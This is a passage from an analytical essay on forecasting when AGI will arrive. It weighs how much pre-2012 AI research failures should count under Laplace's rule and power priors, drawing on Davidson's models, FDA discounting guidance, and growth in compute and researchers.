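The cutoff between old and new failures need not be 2012, so the next table uses different cutoffs. Three of its columns ignore all failures before the cutoff, which is the first year that counts in full, and the other column gives them half weight.

| First year counted in full | Recent failures | Laplace, a0 = 0, by 2030 | Laplace, a0 = 0, by 2050 | Laplace, a0 = 0.5, by 2050 | 1/100, a0 = 0, by 2050 |
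|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 40 | 8.9% | 37% | 30% | 14.7% |
| 2001 | 26 | 13% | 47% | 33% | 16.1% |
| 2012 | 15 | 20% | 60% | 36% | 17.4% |
| 2021 | 6 | 36% | 77% | 38% | 18.6% |

If a forecaster uses Laplace's rule and ignores the old era, the boundary matters as much as anything else she decides. If she counts only the failures after 2020, the chance of AGI is 36% by 2030 and 77% by 2050. At half weight (a0 = 0.5) the boundary hardly matters, so a moderate discount protects her if she picks the wrong year. Moving the boundary from 2012 to 2021 turns nine recent failures into old ones, but each still counts for half, so the weighted total of failures falls by only 4.5.

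With a first-trial probability of 1/100, she could ignore all seventy failures and the chance of AGI by 2050 would still be only 19.5%.

The 77% is suspect for the same reason as the 60% from a 2012 boundary. At the end of 2020, a forecaster with the same prior and no failures to count would have given AGI a 6/7 (86%) chance of arriving by the end of 2026.

### Working backwards from current forecasts

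Setting the forecasting formula equal to one half gives m = N − 1 + F. With one virtual success, the median wait from the end of 2026 is therefore

N − 1 + 55 × a0 + 15 years.

Under Laplace's rule, the median wait for AGI is 71 years if the old era counts in full, which puts the median date in 2097. Each reduction of 0.1 in a0 brings that date forward by five and a half years. At a0 = 0, the wait is 16 years and the median date is 2042, the earliest that discounting the old era can produce. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the earliest median date is 2140, and with 1/300 it is 2340.

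The limit of 2042 depends on using one virtual success. With two virtual successes and the same even chance of success on the first trial, ignoring the old era puts the median in 2034. But at the end of 2011, that prior would have given a 98% chance of AGI by 2026.

Most current forecasts are earlier than these medians, though they do not all concern the same event. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is a June 2026 survey whose panel included AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Forecasters on Metaculus answer separate questions about a weaker and a stronger form of AGI, each defined by a list of tests. The research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023, in what Sarma and colleagues describe as the most recent large expert survey. AI Futures Project's *Q1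 2026 Timelines Update* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
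| AI Impacts, researchers in 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | An AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Mid-2028 |

The first two rows are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The expert panel put the chance of that at 80%, so its conditional median of 2050 means roughly a 40% chance of AGI by that year. This figure is approximate because both numbers are medians of many people's answers. A forecaster using Laplace's rule would reach 40% with an a0 of 0.36. One who started from 1/100 could not reach it with any discount, because the highest probability she could get is 19.5%.

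Even with Laplace's rule, discounting the old era cannot produce a median as early as the Metaculus date for the stronger form of AGI. A median wait of six years requires five effective failures, so the forecaster would have to ignore the whole old era and two thirds of the deep learning era.

The gap can be expressed as the strength of the other evidence she would need. For AGI by the end of 2032, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 3.4% with the old era at full weight and 5% without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if AGI arrives by then divided by its probability if AGI doesn't. To reach an even chance, she needs a ratio of 28 if she counts the old era and 19 if she ignores it. Starting from 1/300, the ratios are 62 and 52, so most of the gap remains in both cases even if she ignores the old era.

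### What the earlier dates rest on

Recent changes in these forecasts are further evidence that forecasters are responding to something other than the count of failures. In the formula, each year of failure moves the median date two years later, because a year has passed and the expected wait has grown by a year. Actual forecasts have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the AI Impacts median for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. On Metaculus, the expected wait shrank from 50 years to five, even for the question that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that all five groups of forecasters it examines have shortened their estimates in recent years.

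Sarma and colleagues think that three kinds of evidence can help predict near-term progress: the growth of computing power, how much investors are willing to spend, and how regularly larger training runs have produced better models. The AI Futures Project relies on a more direct measure, the time horizon published by the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth. The original AI Futures model used these measurements to estimate how much computing power automated coding would require. Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026,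 and the AI Futures Project later reported slightly shorter timelines again.

A calculation that counts 2025 as one more failure leaves out all of this evidence. The evidence is probably a better guide to the next four years than anything that happened before 2012, but a longer time horizon on coding tasks is some way from competence at virtually every cognitive task, which Davidson's definition requires. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has no resolved forecasts to check anyone's accuracy against, and that the wording of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. 80,000 Hours concludes that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

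It is cleaner to choose a0 by asking how relevant the old failures are, and to add the evidence about current systems as a separate step. A forecaster who instead lowers a0 until her result agrees with Metaculus is using the weight on failures from the 1960s to express her opinion of current models. If she later updates on the time horizons as well, she counts the same evidence twice.

### Tipping points

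Medical regulators already expect drug companies to show how much a result depends on borrowed data. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, covers power priors with a fixed discount between 0 and 1. It lists simplicity as an advantage of these priors, and as a drawback that they borrow the same amount whether or not the old and new data agree. It recommends that companies plan analyses with several different strengths of borrowing and show the results in their final reports. The draft is open for comment and would not be binding even when final. The EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, reported a similar emphasis on sensitivity analysis at a workshop that will inform its own future guidance.

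The FDA draft gives an example that resembles the AGI problem. A company testing a drug on children may want to borrow results from earlier adult trials. At full weight, the adult data would often overwhelm the children's data, whatever the new trial found. The old era of AI research outnumbers the deep learning era by almost four to one, so at full weight it dominates the observed record in the same way.

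A tipping-point analysis is one way to report this kind of sensitivity. The analyst starts from a conclusion, such as "the drug works", and finds the value of a0 at which it no longer holds. Readers only have to judge whether the right a0 is above or below that value. In Ibrahim and Chen's study of zidovudine, for example, the tipping point was between average a0 values of 0.02 and 0.53.

For AGI the tipping point has an exact formula. The chance of AGI within m years is at least q whenever a0 is no higher than

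[m × (1 − q)/q − N − 14] / 55.

If the result is above 1, the conclusion holds even when the old era counts in full, and if the result is below 0, the conclusion fails no matter how heavily the old era is discounted.

| Conclusion | 1/2 | 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% by 2030 | a0 up to 0.36 | Never | Never | Never |
| At least 10% by 2050 | Always | Always | Always | Never |
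| At least 15% by 2050 | Always | Always | a0 up to 0.40 | Never |
| At least 25% by 2050 | Always | a0 up to 0.15 | Never | Never |
| At least 50% by 2050 | a0 up to 0.15 | Never | Never | Never |

Only four of the twenty entries depend on the discount. If two forecasters share a first-trial probability but disagree about one of the other sixteen, different views about the relevance of the 1970s cannot explain their disagreement.

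In its draft, the FDA also asks companies to try a range of reasonable priors, which in the AGI case means varying N along with a0. The probability of AGI by 2050 is at least 50% when N + 55 × a0 is no more than 10. Even at a0 = 0, this requires a first-trial probability of at least 1/10, which is five times Davidson's upper limit of 1/50.

The draft notes that it can help to choose the method of borrowing before anyone has seen the results of the earlier trials. A forecaster of AGI cannot do this, because she knows how every year since 1956 turned out and probably has a favourite date in mind. She can still publish her tipping point. If she uses Laplace's rule and believes that AGI is more likely than not by 2050, she must give a failed year before 2012 less than about a seventh of the weight of a failed year since then.

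## Whether failures before deep learning should count

The usual reason for giving the failures before 2012 little weight is hardware. If no computer before about 2010 was powerful enough for AGI by any method, researchers in 1965 and 1995 were bound to fail, whether AGI is easy or hard to build on an adequate machine. Their failures are then not evidence of which is true, and a forecaster should ignore them.

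### The insufficient-hardware argument

Suppose a forecaster considers only two hypotheses, that AGI is easy and that it is hard. Each year of research on adequate computers has a 5% chance of producing AGI if it is easy and a 0.5% chance if it is hard. She initially thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely.

If the old computers were adequate, the chance of failing in all 55 years up to 2011 is 6% (0.95^55) if AGI is easy and 76% (0.995^55) if it is hard. The failures are nearly thirteen times as likely if AGI is hard, so the probability that AGI is easy falls from 50% to 7%. The 15 failures since then lower it to 4%, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2050 is 14%.

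If the old computers were inadequate for AGI, the 55 failures through 2011 were certain whether or not AGI is easy, so the probability that it is easy is still 50% at the end of that year. The 15 failures since then lower it to 33%, which gives a 31% chance of AGI by 2050.

A forecaster probably isn't sure whether computers before 2012 were powerful enough for AGI. Davidson has the same doubt, so he mixes an early regime start-time with a late one. His central estimate gives the late start 15% of the initial weight, and his high estimate gives it 80%. The table applies these and other weights to the two-hypothesis example, where a hardware barrier either made AGI impossible until 2012 or never existed. The second column gives the a0 that would have the same effect as each weight.

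| Initial probability of a hardware barrier | Equivalent a0 | Probability that AGI is easy, end of 2026 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4% | 14% |
| 15% | 0.54 | 11% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.20 | 23% | 25% |
| 80% | 0.06 | 30% | 29% |
| 100% | 0 | 33% | 31% |

A 50% chance that there was a barrier removes four fifths of the old failures' weight. Even if AGI is easy, the 55 failures would then have had at least a 50% chance of happening, compared with 6% if there was certainly no barrier. The forecaster can therefore discount them heavily if she finds the hardware argument plausible, even if it doesn't convince her. She does have to assume that the barrier had gone by 2012.

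### Were the computers too weak?

Davidson's late start-time is 2000, the year when $1 billion would first have bought a machine capable of 10^15 operations per second. His colleague Joe Carlsmith's median estimate is that matching the brain takes that speed. AI researchers did not have budgets that large. Even in 2020, the computing power to train the language model GPT-3 cost only about $4.6 million.

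Davidson also tries a test based on how much computation researchers actually used. He supposes that developers would have to run an AGI for at least two weeks to find its faults. At the brain's speed, a two-week run takes about 10^21 operations. GPT-3's training used about 300 times that many, so on this test researchers overcame the barrier only a few years before 2020. All the failures before 2012, and some later ones, would then be uninformative.

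These dates depend on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, quotes a common figure a thousand times higher than Carlsmith's. In a reply to Bouchard, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the brain needs much less computing power than current language models. If Byrnes is right, researchers may have had powerful enough computers well before 2012 and lacked only the right method. Their failures would then be evidence that the method is hard to find.

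Weak hardware is also hard to separate from weak methods. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis that found better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score on ImageNet by a factor of 44 in seven years. A computer that was too weak for AGI with the methods of 1990 might have been adequate with better ones.

Missing ideas can also justify a discount. If AGI requires several discoveries in sequence, researchers who had made none of them were almost certain to fail. Davidson suggests that someone who thinks the field had no chance in its first ten years should start counting in 1966. But he doesn't think it reasonable to believe that the yearly chance stayed very low for thirty years, given how little anyone knew about the task's difficulty. On that view, a forecaster can dismiss the failures up to about 1986 but should count the 25 from 1987 to 2011. This is equivalent to using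 an a0 of 0.45 for the whole era before deep learning.

A bigger problem for the hardware argument is that computing power may still be insufficient. If AGI needs more than anyone had in 2011, it might need slightly more or a trillion times more. One of Davidson's models assigns a 20% chance that AGI needs more than 10^41 operations and spreads the other 80% evenly over the twenty factors of ten between 10^21 and 10^41. The upper end is his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computation done by all nervous systems in the history of evolution. By 2020, the largest training run had covered fewer than three of the twenty factors. Although the model ignores all failures below 10^21 operations, it gives only a 15% to 29% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on how much developers spend.

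Ignoring the old failures can make up for a much more pessimistic view of how much computation AGI requires. Davidson compares two models. In the first, AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses 10^24 operations, about as many as a brain performs in thirty years, and failures count from 1956. In the second, the even chance comes at 10^41 operations, but failures below 10^21 don't count. The chance of AGI by 2036 is about 12% in the first model and 17% in the second.

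### Earlier booms

Researchers have thought before that they were at the start of a new era. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that a new technological revolution had begun and that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin designing better machines in about 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any human in about 1994. His date had moved sixteen years later in eight years. Laplace's rule also moves a median date two years later for each year of repeated failure, though the match is presumably a coincidence.

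Good was not unusually optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% expected it within 20 to 50 years. Nearly three fifths therefore expected it by 2022.

Investment in AI grew quickly again in the early 1980s, when companies began to make money from expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task. A forecaster at the end of 1985 who thought this was a new era might have counted only the five failures since 1981. Laplace's rule would then have given AGI an 80% chance (24/30) of arriving within 24 years. If she had counted all 29 failures since 1957, the chance would have been 44% (24/54). AGI did not arrive by 2009, so discounting the old failures would have made her forecast worse.

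However, Muehlhauser thinks people often exaggerate the early hype. One famous prediction comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable (it called Alan Turing "Ronald"). Muehlhauser also concludes that the enthusiasm of the 1980s was mostly about useful narrow programs, such as R1, which configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. This leaves only one earlier boom in which many experts expected human-level AI, which is weak evidence of a pattern of failure.

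According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. If hardly anyone was attempting AGI in 1980, it is questionable whether that year should count as a failed attempt. A forecaster who counts only the 17 years from 1957 to 1973 is using an a0 of 0.31. A problem with this choice is that researchers had the weakest computers in the years when they were most openly trying to build a general intelligence.

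### What deep learning inherited

Deep learning continues work from the old era. Researchers were already studying neural networks in the 1960s. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple networks could not do, and funding for neural networks then dwindled to almost nothing, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes. So the researchers of the old era cannot have failed simply because nobody had thought of neural networks. But the loss of funding meant that for many years very few people worked on the approach that later succeeded.

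People choose 2012 in hindsight, because they know how much neural networks improved afterwards. A forecaster in 1985 might have drawn the line at the first profitable expert systems, and one in 1967 might have agreed with Minsky that the revolution had just begun. The record of success and failure shows no change in 2012, since AGI existed in neither 2011 nor 2013. A forecaster who looks through seventy years for the most impressive turning point will find one whether or not the chance of AGI changed then.

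Deep learning may also lack something that earlier researchers failed to find. Bouchard argues that an AGI must match people at learning from few examples and adapting to new problems, and that scaling up language models will not achieve this. Bouchard therefore puts the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%. Some of the post's evidence is out of date. For example, it describes AI agents as failing and unlikely to improve fast, but the time horizons METR measures have lengthened considerably since. The underlying objection could still be right. If researchers have been failing to find the same thing since 1956, a failure in 1985 deserves similar weight to one in 2025.

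Byrnes replies that a new approach can develop very quickly. In 2018 large language models were the subject of a paper or two. Seven years later they could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which almost nobody would have believed in 2018. Bouchard points out that the models were still not AGI after those seven years. But if Byrnes is right about the speed of change, his argument applies to recent failures as well as old ones. The failures of deep learning would be a poor guide to whatever replaces it, and the forecast would depend almost entirely on the initial prior.

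In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) think that disputes like this one are mainly about how technology develops over long periods, so technical knowledge of AI cannot settle them. They describe the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, while its successors grow faster still. Someone who accepts this has a reason to discount every earlier plateau. But such extrapolations also have a poor record. In 1909, starting from the growth of coal mining, the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini conclude that people who consider a transformation inevitable have the heavier burden of proof.

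### Pocock's conditions

In 1976 the medical statistician Stuart Pocock listed six conditions that historical controls should meet before researchers combine them with the controls in a new trial. Two conditions, that the earlier trial was recent and run by largely the same investigators, are of little use for a field that is seventy years old. The other four have reasonable counterparts in AI research.

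- **The same treatment.** Old and new control patients should have received the same standard treatment. The counterpart is the research method. Most researchers in the old era wrote rules and symbols by hand, whereas those in the deep learning era train networks on data. The two eras mostly fail this condition, despite the early work on neural networks.
- **The same measure of outcome.** The eras pass. Davidson's definition of AGI applies to any year, and no program from before 2012 came close to meeting it. The 1972 survey also asked about much the same goal.
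- **Comparable subjects.** Old and new patients should be similar in age, severity of illness and so on. For AGI the subjects are years of research, and these differ greatly in the number of researchers, the money available and above all the computing power. The eras fail.
- **No other reason to expect different results.** The eras fail here as well, because faster computers and better methods are both reasons to expect more success now. An opposing consideration is that researchers may have used up the easier ideas.

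The eras meet one of the four conditions, so a forecaster who followed Pocock would not count old failures in full, but she need not ignore them. Pocock's method kept historical controls and reduced their weight by allowing for a bias of unknown size between them and the new controls.

Applied strictly, the same conditions would also exclude much of the deep learning era, and only the last few years would clearly meet them. In 2013, researchers trained image classifiers with a small fraction of the computing power that developers use for language models in 2026. A forecaster who discounts evidence from 1990 because conditions were different from those in 2026 should therefore explain why she counts evidence from 2013 in full.

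### Does Bayes' theorem allow a discount?

A strict Bayesian can object to any discount, however different the eras are. Bayes' theorem has no discount parameter a0, and if the chance of success was the same every year, a forecaster who gives a failure in 1965 half the weight of one in 2025 has made a mistake.

People who don't update fully on evidence can end up with contradictory beliefs. Davidson gives the example of Alex, who thinks a button is equally likely to make a sound on half of all presses or to never make one. Alex gives the first press a 25% chance of making a sound. If he doesn't revise his opinion of the button after silent presses, he also gives the second and third presses a 25% chance each. This implies a 58% chance of a sound within three presses, although he also believes there is a 50% chance that the button never makes one. He would therefore accept a set of bets that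 is certain to lose him money.

A forecaster who starts discounting old failures partway through has a similar problem. Using Laplace's rule with every failure at full weight, she would have given AGI a 1.8% chance of arriving in 2012 on the last day of 2011. If she decided the next day to halve the weight of the old failures, her estimate would have jumped to 3.4% although she had learned nothing new. Anyone who expected the change could have bought bets on AGI from her at the lower price and sold them back to her at the higher one.

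The usual reply is that the discount stands in for a difference between the eras that the forecaster has not modelled. The hardware example supports this. She applied Bayes' theorem to every failure at full weight, but allowed for the possibility that AGI had been impossible before 2012. Giving this barrier an initial probability of 50% had the same effect as an a0 of 0.20. If she had held these beliefs since 1957, she would never have needed to change her mind about how much the old failures count.

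Some value of a0 always reproduces the full calculation exactly when there are only two hypotheses, but with more than two, a0 is usually an approximation. Suppose the forecaster uses Laplace's rule and gives the hardware barrier an even chance. The full calculation then gives a 17% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 54% chance by 2050. A power prior would need an a0 of about 0.06 to match the 2030 forecast and about 0.09 to match the 2050 forecast, so no single discount can match both, though the difference is small.

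So the objection rules out discounting without a reason. A forecaster who uses an a0 of 0.2 should be able to say what she thinks was different about the old era. If she can describe the difference precisely, she may do better to model it directly.

### Counting recent progress twice

A forecaster who lowers a0 because AI has progressed quickly since 2012, and then raises her forecast for the same reason, counts the progress twice. Suppose she uses Laplace's rule and judges that recent progress is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2050 as if it won't. With the old failures at full weight, her forecast is 25%, and the evidence of progress raises it to 50%. If she first lowers a0 to 0.1 because of the same progress, she starts at 53% and ends at 77%, so the double counting adds 27 points.

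Progress may show both that the field has changed and that AGI is near, so a forecaster can legitimately use it to discount the earlier failures and to estimate when AGI will arrive. A complete model would give the joint probability of the failures and the progress under each hypothesis, counting each once. Without such a model, it is safest to base the discount on what went into the research, such as the growth in computing power. The forecaster can test her discount by asking whether she could have defended it at the start of 2012, before she knew how well deep learning would work. For example, she could have argued then that the old computers were too weak.

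### What a yes-or-no record leaves out

A yes-or-no record of failures leaves out partial progress, so evidence of progress has to come from elsewhere. Davidson illustrates how much this omission could matter with a case in which AGI requires several independent achievements, such as reliable planning and learning from a few examples, and researchers have been attempting all of them since 1956. He applies Laplace's rule to each unfinished achievement separately and multiplies the results. At the end of 2020, this gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one achievement remained, 4% if two remained and 0.8% if three remained. The next table repeats the calculation from the end of 2026 for AGI by 2050, with and without the old failures.

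| Achievements still missing | AGI by 2050, a0 = 1 | AGI by 2050, a0 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 60% |
| Two | 6.4% | 36% |
| Three | 1.6% | 22% |

The discount matters much more when several achievements are missing, because the forecaster applies it to each of them. Ignoring the old failures multiplies the forecast by 2.4 if one achievement is missing and by 13 if three are. The yes-or-no record is the same in all three rows, so she cannot use it to tell which row applies.

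These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because they are calculated as if the achievements were completely independent. Davidson points out that if researchers had completed 997 achievements out of a thousand, that success would not raise the model's probability for the last three. But the researchers would probably have learned something that helped with those three.

For some technologies, a forecaster can measure partial progress directly. Davidson's example is the number of transistors on a chip, which rose steadily enough for people to predict when it would reach a given level without counting the years it had fallen short. There is no accepted measure of this kind for AGI.

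## Setting the discount from growth in compute and research

If a forecaster can measure how much effort went into each year, she can weight old failures by that effort and needs less judgement to choose a discount. If researchers made half as many serious attempts in a typical old year as in a typical recent one, an old year of failure should count half as much as a recent one. Davidson applied this idea to the years before AI research began, and two of his definitions of a trial extend it to the years since.

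### The years before 1956

If each year without AGI since 5000 BC counts as a full trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2%, so Davidson gives those years only fractional weights. He tries three measures for setting the weights, each scaled so that the average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial.

| Weight given to each year | Trials from 5000 BC to 1956 | AGI by 2036, first-trial probability 1/100 | AGI by 2036, 1/300 |
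|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 168 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Growth of the world economy | 220 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Technological progress | 139 | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| None before 1956 | 0 | 8.9% | 4.2% |

Population is the easiest of the three to measure, and it is used because twice as many people should make twice as much progress. He measures technological progress by the growth of French GDP per person, because France has long records and was fairly close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. He considers this the most relevant measure but the most uncertain. It probably undercounts ancient progress, which often led to a larger population instead of a richer one.

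The three measures are quite different, but they give forecasts within about a percentage point of each other. A forecaster who accepts any of them can also include the ancient failures in her initial prior. Davidson points out that, with one virtual success, starting in 5000 BC at 1/100 and adding 139 failures is the same as starting in 1956 at 1/239. The other two measures give 1/268 and 1/320. All three values are close to the 1/300 that he chose based on the history of other technologies.

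These measures are much less useful for comparing 1965 with 2025. World population averaged a little under 5 billion in the old era and a little under 8 billion since, which would give an old year a weight of about 0.6. But the world economy and French incomes both grew faster in the 1960s than in the 2010s, so by either measure a failure in 1965 would count for more than one in 2025. A forecaster comparing two periods of AI research needs to measure the effort that went into AI.

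### Counting researchers

One of Davidson's alternatives to the calendar year is to define a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI. He derives this from a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which

rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ.

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects new research. A positive φ means that earlier progress makes researchers more productive, and a negative φ means that ideas get harder to find. If φ is less than 1, adding up the progress over time gives

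A ∝ R^(1/(1 − φ)),

where R is the total of researcher-years so far. With φ = 0.5, for example, A is proportional to R², so every 1% increase in R improves the technology by 2.01%.

The evidence that φ is below 1 comes from twentieth-century research, in which the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. Davidson then assumes that each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He makes this judgement because he thinks equal percentage improvements bring similar amounts of qualitative progress, and because his uncertainty about how much research AGI will take spans several factors of ten.

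If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, so does the total of researcher-years, and every year contains the same number of trials. A faster-growing field has more trials per year. To convert his first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson takes 4.3% a year as typical growth for a research field, the average for all American research from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11%, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers. A year of AI research then counts as about 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 failures up to 2020 become 159, the 16 years to 2036 become 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is

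40 / (299 + 159 + 40) = 8%.

The forecast probability of AGI was 4.2% when measured in calendar years. The forecast based on research growth depends on poor data. Estimates of the growth of AI research in Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21% a year, which moves the forecast from 3.2% to 11%. If a typical field grows at 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, his central estimate falls from 8% to 5%.

The higher forecast does not discount old failures. If growth is steady, a year in the 1960s contains as many trials as a year in the 2020s. Far fewer people were working on AI then, but the total was much smaller, so each person's work increased it by a larger percentage. Old failures deserve less weight only if growth has sped up.

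The number of AI researchers may have started growing faster. Attendance at the largest AI conferences rose by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018. Suppose the number of researchers grew by 11% a year until the end of 2011 and by 21% a year afterwards. The total of researcher-years then grows by about 17% a year over the 15 years, so a year before the change counts for 0.68 of a year after it. Comparing 11% directly with 21% would give about 0.55, which is too low because, as Davidson explains in a note, the total takes time to catch up when the number of researchers starts growing faster.

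But conference attendance is a doubtful measure of research. Davidson also cites OECD figures showing that AI publications grew 9% a year from 1980 to 2019 but only 3% a year in the last ten years. Those figures would give old failures more weight than recent ones. The data on researchers therefore give little support for a heavy discount.

### Counting compute

Davidson's other definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute (number of computer operations) that anyone has used to train an AI system. He would have preferred to use the total compute used in AI research, but that is harder to measure. The definition assumes that larger training runs drive progress towards AGI.

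He needs a way to convert between compute and research. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for ImageNet 44-fold, or about 5.5 doublings, in about the time that total researcher-years doubled once. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute, but notes that the true figure may be higher because researchers also contribute in other ways.

He counts from the compute that $1 would buy in 1956 to the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. He estimates that the price of compute fell by a factor of 10^11 in that time and expects it to fall another hundredfold by 2036. He assumes that the most expensive training run by 2036 will cost $100 million in a conservative case and $100 billion in an aggressive one. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% in the conservative case and 13% in the aggressive one. These chances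 rise to 13% and 22% if one doubling of research is worth only one doubling of compute, and fall to 4.4% and 8.1% if it is worth ten.

Davidson averages these results with three models based on biological estimates of the compute that AGI needs, which gives him a central estimate of 15%.

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
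| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

A late start-time matters more when trials are defined by research or compute than by calendar years. It raises the high estimate by three percentage points for calendar years but by ten for researcher-years, because a fast-growing field has accumulated more failed trials and the late start removes most of them. The central estimate for researcher-years rises only from 8% to 10%. The central estimate for compute, 15%, already gives half its weight to models with a late start, which Davidson justifies by the possibility that earlier computers were too weak. Without those models, the estimate would be about 12%.

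The growth of inputs also affects how the probability is spread over time. Epoch AI reads Davidson's combined forecast as about 6% for AGI before 2030 and 11% before 2050. The nine years after 2020 therefore get slightly more probability than the following twenty, partly because he assumed spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2036 and then stop growing.

### Spending since 2020

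Since GPT-3, developers have spent much more than Davidson assumed. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending probably reached Davidson's conservative figure for 2036 about thirteen years early. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion, Davidson's central assumption for 2036. These figures come from executives' remarks and may include costs other than compute, but the difference in timing is too large for that to matter much.

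Davidson had reasons to expect this. He called the $100 million figure conservative because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. He also thought $100 billion was plausible only if earlier investments gave promising results.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the most advanced models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold, compute doubles about every five months. The conservative case allowed for 11 doublings between 2020 and 2036, and at this rate they took less than five years. The aggressive case allowed for 21, which would take about nine years.

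Faster growth can lower the forecast as well as raise it. A forecaster who accepted the conservative case in 2020 gave AGI a 7% chance of arriving by the time compute had doubled 11 times. Developers have since used that much compute without producing AGI, so the trials in those doublings now count as failures. Her forecast for 2036 now depends on growth that she did not expect.

### A discount from compute growth

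*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), is the standard source for the years before deep learning. They found that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The change came close to 2012, which gives the forecaster a reason to put the boundary there that doesn't depend on how well deep learning later worked.

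Compute used to double every 20 months, or 0.6 times a year. It now grows fivefold a year, which is 2.3 doublings, so it doubles about four times as often. If every doubling has the same chance of producing AGI, a year in the old era counts for about 0.25 of a year in the deep learning era, and the 55 old failures count as 13.75. The old era contains about 33 doublings and the deep learning era about 35, so by this measure the two eras provide almost equal amounts of evidence.

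This discount is easier to defend than one based on a general impression that the field has changed. The forecaster gives every doubling its full weight under Bayes' theorem, and old years count for less only because they contain fewer doublings. The discount could still count recent progress twice, because investors pay for larger training runs when smaller ones have gone well.

The exact discount is uncertain. Using the six-month doubling time for the whole deep learning era gives 0.3 instead of 0.25, and basing it on growth in researchers gives 0.68. Davidson proposes that future work define a trial by research and compute together. With his exchange rate of one to five and the same assumed growth in researchers, this combined measure gives about 0.4.

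The choice of discount has little effect when the first-trial probability is 1/100. If each new year counts as one trial, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 12.4% with no discount, 13.7% with a discount of 0.68, and 15.8% with a discount of 0.25.

### Which year counts as one trial?

Compute growth shows that a new year is worth about four old ones, but not how many trials either contains. The forecaster could count a new year as one trial and an old year as a quarter of a trial, or an old year as one trial and a new year as four. The discount is 0.25 in both cases. The next table assumes that present growth continues until 2050.

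| First-trial probability | AGI by 2050, no discount | New year counts as one trial | Old year counts as one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 16% | 31% |
| 1/300 | 6% | 7% | 19% |

At 1/100, discounting the old failures adds less than four points to the forecast, and changing the unit then adds another fifteen. To get the 31%, the forecaster counts 55 trials in the old era, 60 in the deep learning era and 96 in the 24 years to 2050:

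96 / (99 + 55 + 60 + 96) = 31%.

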